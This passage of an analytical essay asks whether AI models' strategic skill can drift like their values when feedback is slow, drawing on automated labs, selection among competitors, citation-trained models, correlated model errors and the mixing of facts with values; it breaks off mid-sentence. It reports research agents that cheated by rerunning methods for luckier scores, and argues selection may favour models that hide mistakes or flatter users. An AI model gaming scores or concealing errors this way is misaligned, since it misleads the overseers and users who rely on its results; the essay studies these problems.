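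Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) disputed those claims in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. To identify a material, a laboratory sends X-rays through a powder of it and compares the resulting pattern with the patterns of known or predicted crystals. Software can confuse the patterns of an ordered crystal, in which each kind of atom has its own place, and a disordered crystal of the same elements, in which different atoms share the same places at random. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials, and that about 27 of its 41 claimed successes were probably known disordered materials.

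Gerbrand Ceder, one of the laboratory's leaders, replied with further evidence that the compounds contained the right elements, according to VentureBeat. That doesn't settle the dispute, because the critics were asking how the atoms were arranged. Ceder accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, and said the purpose had been to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory can do. The robots seem to have worked well, but the software that judged their results did not. If the A-Lab had learned from those judgments, it would have become better at making known materials that the software misidentified as new, and its speed would have made this happen sooner.

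*Kosmos* (2025) describes an AI scientist built by the company Edison Scientific. Outside research groups supplied data, and scientists assessed what the system reported. Its data analysis was more accurate than its synthesis, which combined several findings into a broader conclusion. Anyone with the data can rerun an analysis and compare the numbers, but deciding what several findings mean together takes judgement, and no program can check the answer in the same way.

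### Automated research on AI conduct

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied automated experiments to the behavior of AI models. They chose ten faults that researchers can already measure, such as deception, flattery and complying with harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score from a separate program and tried again.

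The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.40 to 0.70 would have closed half the gap to 1.00. Each fault had three to five tests, and the program combined their results with a geometric mean. Closing 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another gives √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%, and making no progress on any one test gives zero overall. Combining several tests mattered because when the agents worked on only one, their gains did not carry over to others.

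For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic. The comparison favours the agents because their figure is the best of about 150 attempts, while the 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score. It still shows how much a quick score helps when it can be used repeatedly.

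The tests for lost skill could miss large losses. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on a skill fell entirely below the untrained model's. On a test of following instructions, with 200 prompts and a score around 70%, each interval extends about 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 6.4 points either way, so a method could lose nearly 13 points and still pass. Scores on this test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Some of the improvement in conduct may therefore have come with a loss of skill that the experiment was too small to detect.

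The researchers also caught the agents cheating with 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, an agent reran the same method to get a luckier score. The best of many such scores overstates how well the method works. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and none became a winning method.

This is feedback on values in Pope and Millidge's sense, and the experiment shows that developers can produce it in volume. But people first had to notice each fault, agree that it was bad and write a test for it. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents would have nothing to work with for a fault nobody has yet seen.

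### Results that nobody can hurry

Some faults in an AI system's conduct may appear only after days of independent work. An agent with 48 hours can fit in at most 96 half-hour training runs, but it can't finish even one useful test for a fault that takes three days to appear. Chen and colleagues worry that conduct will therefore improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to get feedback on. That would support the asymmetry claim, though Chen and colleagues are concerned with how fast conduct improves, not whether it can.

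Drug companies face the same limit, because a robot can't make a patient's disease run its course any faster. They often rely on a quick measurement, such as whether a compound binds to its target, instead of waiting for the slow result, and that measurement can mislead them as a simulator can. Suppose 10 of 1,000 compounds would help patients, and the quick test passes 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It will pass 9 useful compounds and about 50 useless ones, so only about 15% of those that pass will help. Testing ten times as many similar compounds will find ten times as many useful ones, but the share will still be about 15%. To raise it, the company needs a better test, and it can find out whether a test is better only by waiting for results from patients.

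Governments can also get faster feedback on the parts of crisis management they can rehearse. They can test missiles, check that messages get through and have officials practise decisions under pressure. An AI system could learn from this, and a government whose messages arrive on time is less likely to start a war by mistake. But when officials rehearse a blockade, someone on their own side has to decide how the enemy responds.

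## Whether selection among many competitors supplies the missing feedback

Rehearsals, simulations and automated laboratories give a learner more results to learn from. Another reply to the critics is that nobody has to learn anything if many competitors try different things and the failures disappear. Badly run firms go bankrupt, armies with bad tactics lose, customs that harm a group may die out with it, and developers replace AI models that disappoint. The survivors may then have good strategies even if none of them can explain why those strategies work. If this held for strategy in general, strategic skill couldn't drift very far, because competition would keep removing the systems that drifted toward worse strategies.

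### Success without foresight

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will end up, although no traveller planned anything. If the stations move to another road, the traffic will move too, even though no driver changes course.

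Firms need profit to keep going, so those that make one survive, whether through reasoning or luck. Suppose wages rise, and every owner tells an interviewer that they will keep the same number of workers. Firms that already used fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up using less labour even though no owner changed anything.

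Alchian also explains why a single firm often can't do this by trial and error. That would work only if the firm could tell whether each trial had gone better than the alternatives, and if every step towards the best policy were an improvement. He compares the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but might have to go down before it could reach a higher one. When conditions keep changing, the firm can't compare one trial with the next. A successful policy can still emerge in the economy, because many firms are trying different things at once.

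Selection can reward firms that lack strategic skill. Alchian points out that a firm only has to beat its actual rivals, so some firms will win even if all of them are poor strategists. He also says that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to bold and lucky people rather than careful ones. Selection is therefore least reliable as a test of skill in highly uncertain fields, which are the ones that critics of the asymmetry claim worry about.

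### A wheel that nobody understood

Some anthropologists make a similar argument about culture. People without laboratories or written physics built kayaks and bows that are hard to explain even with modern science. These anthropologists argue that each generation copied the tools it inherited and kept the small changes that worked, until the tools were better than any one maker could have designed.

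Researchers tested the idea in 2019 with students in Lille, France. Working in 14 chains of five, the students tried to speed up a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two settings and the resulting speeds. The average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, and the fastest possible speed was about 154. The researchers also asked each student to predict the faster wheel in each of ten pairs. The students did better than chance, but the fifth in a chain did no better than the first.

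In 14 other chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Most of the theories were wrong or incomplete, and students who inherited a theory about one factor tried a narrower range of settings and understood the other factor less well.

Critics can accept these findings, because the experiment removed understanding but kept the feedback. Each student learned the wheel's speed within moments, on a track that never changed. The result shows that a chain of people can build up skill they can't explain, but not that they could do so if they learned the speeds years later or if the speeds depended mostly on luck. People who don't know why a design works may also have trouble telling when it will stop working, for example on a longer track.

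### What selection needs

Selection improves a skill only if competitors differ in it, others copy the survivors faithfully, there are enough rounds, and success depends on that skill. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, shows how these conditions combine in a single round:

change in average skill = [Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)] / *w̄*

Here *z* is a competitor's skill, *w* is the number of successors it leaves, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Δ*z* is how much skill changes in copying. Cov measures how much skill and number of successors vary together, and E means the average. Suppose half the firms in an industry score 70 for skill and half score 50. If the better firms leave 1.2 successors each and the others leave 0.8, Cov is 2 and *w̄* is 1, so perfect copying would raise the average from 60 to 62. If every successor lost 2 points in copying, the average would stay at 60.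 If the number of successors depended only on luck, selection would not tend to raise the average at all.

Selection among firms seems to be limited by how poorly firms copy themselves. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that firms vary and that markets select among them, but that a firm can't reproduce itself as a bacterium can. A company's new division may have none of the qualities that made the parent good. The essay points to large, lasting differences in efficiency between firms, which faithful copying and strong selection should have removed. It gives no figures for these differences, and weak competition could also explain them.

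Alchian expected firms to imitate the visible habits of successful rivals, such as their usual mark-ups or advertising policies, and sometimes improve on them by accident. The economist Sidney Winter objected that if a firm's success didn't come from a deliberate choice, other firms can't learn what to copy. Bankruptcy doesn't help them much, because it provides at most one bit of information about the millions or billions of decisions a company made before it failed.

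Selection among customs has the same problem. Large cultures rarely die out, and each contains thousands of practices, so the end of one culture is very weak evidence about any particular practice. The essay contrasts farming, where traditional methods became fairly good, with traditional medicine, where most remedies didn't work. A harvest comes regularly, matters a lot and has fairly simple causes, but a sick person may recover whatever the healer does. Farming therefore meets much the same conditions that Kahneman and Klein set for intuitive skill. If the contrast is right, selection has worked best for customs where people could also have learned directly from results.

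### Lucky survivors

Long survival isn't proof of skill either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as its players are level again. The chance that a pair is still playing after *n* tosses is about √(2/(π*n*)). Ten years is about 105 million tosses, so about 80 pairs would still be playing, close to Alchian's figure of a hundred or so. In each of those pairs, one player would have led for ten years by luck alone. We can't tell whether a firm that has lasted a century was well run unless we know how many firms started out and what risks they took.

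Investors who choose fund managers by their records have the same problem. Suppose 100 of 10,000 managers are skilled and have a 60% chance of beating the market in any year, while the rest have a 50% chance. After ten years, about 9.7 unskilled managers will have beaten the market every year (9,900 / 2¹⁰), but only about 0.6 skilled ones (100 × 0.6¹⁰). An investor who hires a manager with a perfect record will probably get an unskilled one. If half of all managers were skilled, about 30 of the 35 perfect records would belong to skilled managers.

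How much of a perfect record is luck therefore depends on how common skill is, which the record itself doesn't show. The whole field's results help a little. Luck alone would produce about ten perfect records among 10,000 managers, so 35 would be strong evidence that some managers are skilled. But ten perfect records wouldn't rule out a hundred skilled managers.

### Choosing between AI models

AI models meet the copying condition better than any firm or fund manager. A developer can duplicate a good model exactly and build the next version from it. New versions also appear often, so selection runs for many rounds. The main doubt is whether success depends on strategic skill.

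Developers might compare model versions by ratings, usage and revenue. A user may give a rating within seconds, and it mostly reflects whether the answer seemed good. Usage builds up over weeks and shows that people came back, perhaps because the model was useful and perhaps because they enjoyed talking to it. Revenue takes longer and depends less on whether the model is pleasant to talk to, since a company will eventually stop paying for a coding tool that breaks its software. But all three signals arrive too early to show whether a strategy worked after five years.

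A shopkeeper might ask two versions of a model about opening a second shop. One encourages her, and the other points out that there aren't enough customers for two. She prefers the first answer, renews her subscription and opens the shop, which closes three years later. By then the developer has probably replaced both versions, and she may blame the rent. Even with thousands of such users, the developer would have to connect each piece of advice to a result years later, and then work out whether bad advice or bad luck caused each failure.

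Each round of selection also provides little information. Choosing the best of 16 candidate versions gives at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, however many ratings went into the choice. That may be enough to reject a clumsy version, but it can't correct thousands of small habits of judgement.

Selection might still improve strategy as a by-product. Customers who pay for code reward sound reasoning, and if sound reasoning also improves strategy, strategic skill will rise too. So Cov in the Price equation can be positive even for a skill that no customer can judge. But this argument assumes that general skill carries over to strategy. The weak version of the asymmetry claim rests on the same assumption, so the argument can't serve as separate support for that version. Cov can also be negative. If users like flattery, and flattery makes strategic advice worse, selection will lower strategic skill.

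### Training taste on citations

Some researchers use a slower signal, the number of later papers that cite a piece of work. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong, Li and colleagues made 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They rewarded a model for picking the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Its accuracy on 1,000 test pairs rose from 69.7% to 82.7%. A version trained only on computer science improved from 64.4% to 70.9% on physics papers, so part of what it learned carried over. The gains also held for pairs of papers linked to the same academic or on similar topics, so the model wasn't relying only on famous names or fashionable subjects.

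The trained model was also right 86.3% of the time about which paper had received more attention online. Good work may attract both citations and attention, but the model could do well on both tests by learning what gets noticed. In *LLM-Metrics*, Shen (2026) says the faults of citation counts include delay, differences between disciplines and "Matthew effects", the tendency of well-known work to attract still more recognition. Tong and colleagues accept that some papers become influential only after years with few citations.

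*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) sorts citations per year into five levels. Suppose one paper gets 30 citations a year for three years and then none, while another gets none for ten years and then 100 a year. After three years, the first averages 30 ("high") and the second averages 0 ("very low"). After fifteen years, the first averages 6 ("medium") and the second averages 33 ("high"). A model trained on the three-year averages would learn the wrong ranking.

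Both teams then used their citation models as rewards to train other models to propose research ideas. Three AI graders judged by majority vote that 51.7% of the ideas from Kale and colleagues' trained model had impact, against 30.7% before training. But one grader approved 81.8% of the trained model's ideas and another only 19.9%. AI judges also preferred the ideas from Tong and colleagues' larger idea generator to those from its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons. When the team trained it with a reward model that had never learned from citations, the judges still preferred its ideas in 73.0% of comparisons, so the citations contributed only part of the gain. Neither team tested the ideas by carrying out the research.

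Other groups have tried to avoid the delay. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) describes training models on records of which journal accepted each paper, which replaces later researchers' judgement with that of editors and reviewers. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model information about how research had turned out, and used the teacher to correct the instructions of a "student" model that received only the proposal. They also asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare proposals, and some made opposite choices about the same pair. A model trained on a whole field's citations may therefore learn average preferences that few researchers share.

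Citations are still a better signal of long-term skill than users' ratings, because researchers often stop citing a method that fails when others try it. But if a choice takes twenty years to show its value, citations can't reflect that value until then, and a field that shares a mistake may keep citing work that repeats it.

### When there is only one trial

The best argument for selection is that it can deal with events nobody foresaw. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) contrast two ways of preparing for such events. Most AI developers collect the problems they can anticipate, train one system on them and release it. Evolution keeps producing varied organisms, and unexpected events remove some of them. Zebra mussels had never lived in North America before they reached the Great Lakes in the 1980s, yet they spread rapidly.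 Lehman and colleagues think markets and science work largely in the same way. Selection also has no fixed time limit, so it can penalise a strategy whose faults take decades to appear.

But selection needs many failures, and they must not all happen at once. Lehman and colleagues cite the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007, which they trace partly to the mistaken assumption that large numbers of risky loans would not default together. Suppose reckless banks grow by 12% a year and cautious ones by 8%, and a reckless bank has a 4% chance of collapsing in any year. If the collapses are independent, about four in every hundred reckless banks will fail each year, and the others can learn from them. If the reckless banks all depend on the same housing market, they will collapse together, about once in 25 years. The chance of ten years without a collapse is then 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66%, and in that time a reckless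 bank will triple in size while a cautious one only doubles, so selection will favour recklessness until the crash.

Cautious banks can survive a banking crash and be copied, but a nuclear war could destroy cautious governments along with reckless ones. Suppose a government makes threats in every crisis, wins concessions 98% of the time and starts a nuclear war 2% of the time. After five crises, there is a 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% chance that its threats have brought only gains, and other governments may imitate it. If war then comes and destroys its cautious neighbours too, caution will have gained no advantage over threats. Selection could favour caution only if there were many separate worlds and the surviving ones replaced those that were lost. Governments can learn something from smaller wars and accidents, but one that handles these well may still handle a nuclear crisis badly.

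### Selection also acts on values

Competition complicates the asymmetry claim, because it can penalise a competitor for its aims. A firm that puts its staff's comfort well above profit may lose to a harsher rival, and an AI model that lectures its users may lose them. In the trough picture, competition tilts the trough along its length, which represents aims. Companies that train their models separately could end up with models with similar aims, because their customers reward similar conduct.

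Selection favours aims that help a system get chosen, and these may not be the aims its developers intended. In Alchian's account, markets keep profitable firms whatever their motives. Similarly, a model that helps people because it cares about them and one that helps them in order to be used are equally likely to be chosen if they act alike. When they act differently, the second may have the advantage, for example when it can hide a mistake or when the harm falls on people who aren't customers.

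Where results are clear, selection corrects skill in a more useful direction than it corrects values. A strategy that bankrupts a firm was usually bad whatever the owners wanted, whereas a firm can prosper for decades by hiding the pollution it causes. Part of the asymmetry claim therefore survives, even though competition acts on both skill and values. The difference shrinks where nobody sees the results in time. The shopkeeper's high rating rewarded both bad strategy and flattery, so a developer who relied on it would make the model a worse strategist and a less honest adviser.

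## Whether models scatter, find the truth or share the same mistakes

If two companies separately train AI strategic advisers, critics of the asymmetry claim expect the advisers to disagree, and its defenders expect them to converge on the better strategy. But the advisers could agree on a bad strategy because they share an error.

A formula from statistics separates the three outcomes:

average squared error = bias² + variance

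Bias is the gap between the models' average forecast and what happened. Variance is how far the individual forecasts spread around that average. Suppose five models forecast whether a ceasefire will last a year, and it does, so the outcome counts as 1.

| Five forecasts | Average | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 | Near the truth |
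| 0.10, 0.90, 0.50, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.33 | Scatter |
| 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.002 | 0.5645 | Shared error |

Averaging several forecasts removes the variance but leaves the bias. It would cut a government's squared error from 0.33 to 0.25 for the scattered forecasts, but only from 0.5645 to 0.5625 for those in the last row. Adding a hundred more models like the ones in the last row wouldn't help.

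One event can't prove a shared error, because events with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time. But if the models give each of a hundred ceasefires a 25% chance of lasting and 70 last instead of about 25, they share a large error. Researchers can calculate the variance as soon as the models answer, but they need many outcomes to estimate the bias. Where outcomes are rare, they can't tell whether models that agree are right or share an error.

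### Mistakes that doctors shared

Medicine offers some evidence of how often experts share an error, because researchers eventually test some established practices. In *A decade of reversal* (2013), Prasad, Vandross and colleagues reviewed ten years of articles in a leading journal. Of the 363 that tested an established practice, 146 found it no better than an older or simpler alternative, a result called a medical reversal. Another 138 supported the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

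*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials, or about 24% of the 1,644 trials that tested established practices. In cancer medicine, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals among 495 such trials, or about 13%. These percentages don't apply to medicine as a whole, since researchers tend to test practices they already doubt. Some reversals may also be mistaken. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found later reviews that confirmed 53% of theirs, but for the others the reviews were inconclusive or didn't exist.

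Doctors long advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, and did so until the early 1990s. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock gave this advice in a book that sold about 50 million copies. The advice was wrong, because babies who sleep on their fronts are more likely to die suddenly and without explanation.

Few doctors could have discovered this from their own patients. Finland once had 0.5 to 0.6 such deaths per 1,000 births, according to *Obstructive sleep apnea is position dependent in young infants*. Suppose the rate is 0.3 per 1,000 for babies who sleep on their backs and 0.9 for those who sleep on their fronts. A doctor who cares for 1,500 of each over a career can expect about one death among the front sleepers and probably none among the others. She has about a 40% chance of seeing at least as many deaths among the back sleepers as among the front sleepers. If she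 gives every parent the usual advice, she has no back sleepers to compare with the front sleepers.

Researchers had better evidence than she did, but it was spread across separate studies. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2005) combined the studies available by 1970 and found that front sleeping multiplied the odds of sudden death by about 2.9. *How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article* quotes their estimate that a review at that time might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the United Kingdom. In 1992 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended against front sleeping, and deaths fell sharply afterward. *The changing concept of sudden infant death syndrome* (2005) cautions that part of the later fall may be due to doctors recording such deaths under other causes.

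If a language model had been trained on everything published by 1970, its training data would have included many copies of the advice and a few studies that contradicted it. The model would have repeated the error if it imitated what most people wrote, but it could have found the error without any new experiment if it weighed the studies carefully. Byrnes thinks discernment can sometimes find errors this way.

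Careful reading would have helped less with a later mistake. Doctors gave heart attack survivors certain drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, which were associated with sudden death. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) describes a trial that counted deaths instead of heartbeats. Over about ten months, 56 of 730 patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo. Earlier studies had measured extra heartbeats, which gave quicker results, and the drugs did reduce them.

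Experts may also have agreed less than they seemed to. Leefmann draws on an account by the philosopher Bennett Holman, in which many cardiologists doubted that suppressing extra heartbeats was a good enough measure of a drug's benefit. The leader of an important conference, who had support from drug companies, steered it towards accepting that measure, and the companies then promoted favourable studies. A model trained on the published literature would have learned from a record that overstated how much the experts agreed. Doctors may then have overcorrected. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they wrongly extended the trial's warning to patients with other heart conditions.

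### Findings that fail when researchers repeat them

Replication projects repeat published studies to see whether the results hold up. Psychology's failed replications drew wide attention after 2015, and *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports similar rates in other social sciences. In the study it covers, Andrew Tyner and colleagues retested 274 findings from 164 papers. About 55% held up, and those effects were roughly half their original size (*Should We Trust Social Science Research?*, The Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter).

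A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to tell whether it was. Combining the two still showed an effect in 59% to 81% of the pairs, depending on the method.

The exaggerated effects in the social science literature are a clearer example of shared error, because training rewards every model that learns from that literature for predicting them. GPT-4's forecasts of effects in social science experiments were also about twice the real size, perhaps for this reason.

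Some errors survive because nobody checks, even when a check would be quick. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026), teams tried to recalculate the results of recent psychology papers from the raw data and fully succeeded for only 28.4% of the papers.

### Models that pick the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models from one leaderboard on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

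Random guessing is a weak baseline because exam writers design wrong options to be tempting. Two people who had studied separately would probably also pick the same wrong option more than a third of the time when both erred. Accurate models may share more errors simply because they mostly miss the trickiest questions, or questions where the official answer is wrong.

Models also scatter on some hard questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged fairly evenly from 23% to 100%, so the models mostly chose the same wrong answer on some questions and split on others.

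Shared errors make it less useful to consult several models. If fifteen models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 99.6% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. But the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they could outvote the ones that were right.

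Shared errors also affect training when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a grader overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Training a model on such grades would reinforce the mistakes it shares with the grader.

When models share errors in social judgement, the errors can go unnoticed. Kim and colleagues simulated twenty firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, only 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Many of them may have been poor candidates, but no firm would find out which were good, just as the personnel manager never sees how rejected candidates would have performed.

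### Forecasts that miss together

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions with known outcomes. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. Spiro concludes that the three models act like one forecaster with some random noise.

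The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both models. Suppose two people who know nothing make separate random forecasts with a variance of 0.04, on questions where half the outcomes are "yes". Outcomes of 0 and 1 in equal numbers have a variance of 0.25, so the correlation between the two people's errors would be

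0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

although their forecasts have nothing to do with each other. Better evidence of shared error is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Spiro also compared the models with people across five topics. On questions settled before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people's errors and the models' errors followed much the same pattern across topics, with a correlation of 0.87. He suggests the models learned these biases from human writing. But on later questions the correlation was −0.28, and five topics are too few to support much of a conclusion.

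*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) discusses research in which the most accurate models did not necessarily make the best group, because their forecasts were too similar. Human teams have the same problem. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines COVID-19 forecasts that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined from many teams. The typical model had 13% less error than a simple baseline, and the combined forecast had 34% less. If 28 such models had been unbiased and independent, averaging them would have cut the typical error by more than 80% (a factor of √28 ≈ 5.3).

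### Similar answers where nothing is right or wrong

If the critics are right, different models should give widely varying answers to requests that have no correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models a hundred such requests, including one for a metaphor about time, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Different models' answers to the same request scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, while unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

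Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They found that even answers with different ideas typically scored about 0.7 for similarity. Part of the effect remained, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river.

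Neither team had human answers for comparison, and the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so the models may be no more predictable than people. Schaeffer and colleagues also got more varied answers by asking for something less clichéd, though more of those answers were hard to classify. If models also give similar answers about a crisis, a government that consults five of them might get the same plan five times, whereas Kennedy's advisers proposed both air strikes and a blockade during the Cuban missile crisis.

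Models do scatter in finer details. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compared models whose training began from different random numbers. Their predictions converged for common words, but predictions for other words could end up further apart than before training. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared how models represent sentences internally. The representations broadly matched on which sentences were alike, but matched less on small differences between similar ones. Two AI strategic advisers might therefore give the same general advice but differ on details that few people have written about.

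### Whether values converge too

Models from different companies seem to converge in their stated preferences, although their values should differ if nothing corrects them. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated how strongly models prefer some outcomes to others and found that larger models had more similar preferences. The researchers suspect that the cause is pretraining on overlapping data. They also found similar political views in most models.

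*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the values of GPT models became more concentrated from GPT-2 to GPT-5. But training models to follow instructions shifted their values in directions that varied from model to model.

These results count against the idea that nothing favours one set of aims over another, since human writing seems to draw models towards similar aims. But, as Soares would point out, a model's stated preferences may not predict what it does when it has real choices.

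### How human opinion anchors skill

In their fourth step, the critics predict that without automatic checks, different systems will settle on different strategies. But current evidence suggests that systems usually stay close to human opinion, and so close to one another. Untested skills therefore don't drift as freely as values supposedly do under the asymmetry claim. However, today's models don't show free drift in their stated values either, probably because they learn both skills and stated values largely from the same writing.

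Anchoring a model to human opinion limits how bad its strategy can be, because people have learned some things about war, business and government. But the model also picks up people's mistakes, and mistakes that models share are harder to notice than disagreements between them. Officials would know that at least one system was wrong if two companies' systems gave contradictory advice in a nuclear crisis, but they might take it as confirmation if both recommended the same threat.

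But none of these studies tested strategy directly. Payne's simulated crises come closest, and in them the models were all unwilling to concede but differed in how far they held back. The anchor may also weaken as developers rely more on self-play, which can leave separately trained programs with incompatible habits.

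## Whether skill can be told from values when nothing settles the answer

A model that learns strategy from human writing learns from people who disagreed about what to aim for as well as how to achieve it. An official who defended the blockade of Cuba may have been forecasting what the Soviet Union would do, judging how much risk a government may impose on its people, or both. According to the asymmetry claim, reality corrects mistaken forecasts but not aims. Applying the claim requires telling the two apart, which is hardest in the fields with the weakest feedback.

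### One decision taken apart

Suppose a country's advisers want it to spend an extra $8 billion a year on air defences. They think this would cut the chance of war with a rival from 1% a year to 0.8%. A war would kill 200,000 of the country's people and cost it $1 trillion. The spending is worthwhile if

*r* × (*D* × *v* + *M*) > *C*

where *r* is the fall in the yearly chance of war, *D* is the number of deaths, *v* is the most the country should pay to prevent one death, *M* is the money a war would cost and *C* is the price of the defences. With the advisers' figures, 0.002 × (200,000 × *v* + $1 trillion) has to exceed $8 billion, so *v* has to exceed $15 million.

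The price is a question of fact, and accountants will know within a year whether the advisers got it right. Deaths and damage are also questions of fact, though nobody can count them before a war. The fall in risk, *r*, is a question of strategy because it depends on what the rival does. If the rival feels threatened and builds more missiles, *r* could be negative. How much to pay to prevent a death is a question of value.

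Outcomes provide evidence about *r*, but far too slowly to help. The test that needed 783 decisions to detect a strategist's 5-point edge would need about 18,000 years of records to tell a yearly risk of 0.8% from one of 1%, and the rival would have to behave the same way throughout. Outcomes provide no evidence about *v*. Whether or not war broke out, the result wouldn't show that $15 million was too much or too little to pay for a life. Living through a war might convince people that the country should have paid more, and living through years of underfunded hospitals might convince people that it should have paid less, but no later event could settle which group was right.

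Some numbers that look factual depend on value judgements. The figure of 200,000 deaths includes only the country's own people. If the war would kill as many on the other side, and the country counts them equally, the spending becomes worthwhile once *v* exceeds $7.5 million. If an adviser discounts future deaths by 3% a year, a death 30 years from now counts as 0.41 of a death today. An adviser who gives a single figure for the harm of a war has already chosen whose deaths to count and how much to discount future ones, perhaps without noticing.

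Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can remove such choices completely. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of philosophers on whether ideal scientific reasoning depends on values other than those concerned with knowledge itself. Of those who answered, 44% thought it must, 18% thought it cannot, and 31% thought it could go either way.

### What a single rating teaches

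A government can avoid part of the problem by asking its advisers only for *r* and choosing *v* itself. A model trained on ratings of its final advice gets no separate feedback on *r* and *v*. Suppose it recommends against the air defences and a rater marks it down. The rating pushes the model to favour the spending more, but doesn't show whether it should change *r*, *v* or both. The table gives combinations of *r* and *v* at which the spending breaks even.

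| Fall in the yearly chance of war | Value of preventing one death |
|---|---|
| 0.4 percentage points | $5 million |
| 0.2 percentage points | $15 million |
| 0.1 percentage points | $35 million |

The model can get a better rating by becoming more confident in air defences or by placing a higher value on lives. One rating therefore shapes both its strategic skill and its values. Two models could learn to give the same advice about air defences for different reasons, then disagree about a vaccination programme, where the value of a life still matters but no rival is involved.

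Developers could have raters score each part separately, as they do with rubrics. That would help with *v*, since raters know what they would endorse, but they would still have only their own opinions about the rival when scoring *r*.

The same weakness lets flattery pass for wisdom. Suppose that when two answers agree equally with a rater's views, the rater picks the better-reasoned one 55% of the time, and that when two answers are equally well reasoned, the rater picks the more agreeable one 70% of the time. If the two tendencies act independently on the odds, a worse-reasoned but more agreeable answer will beat a better one by

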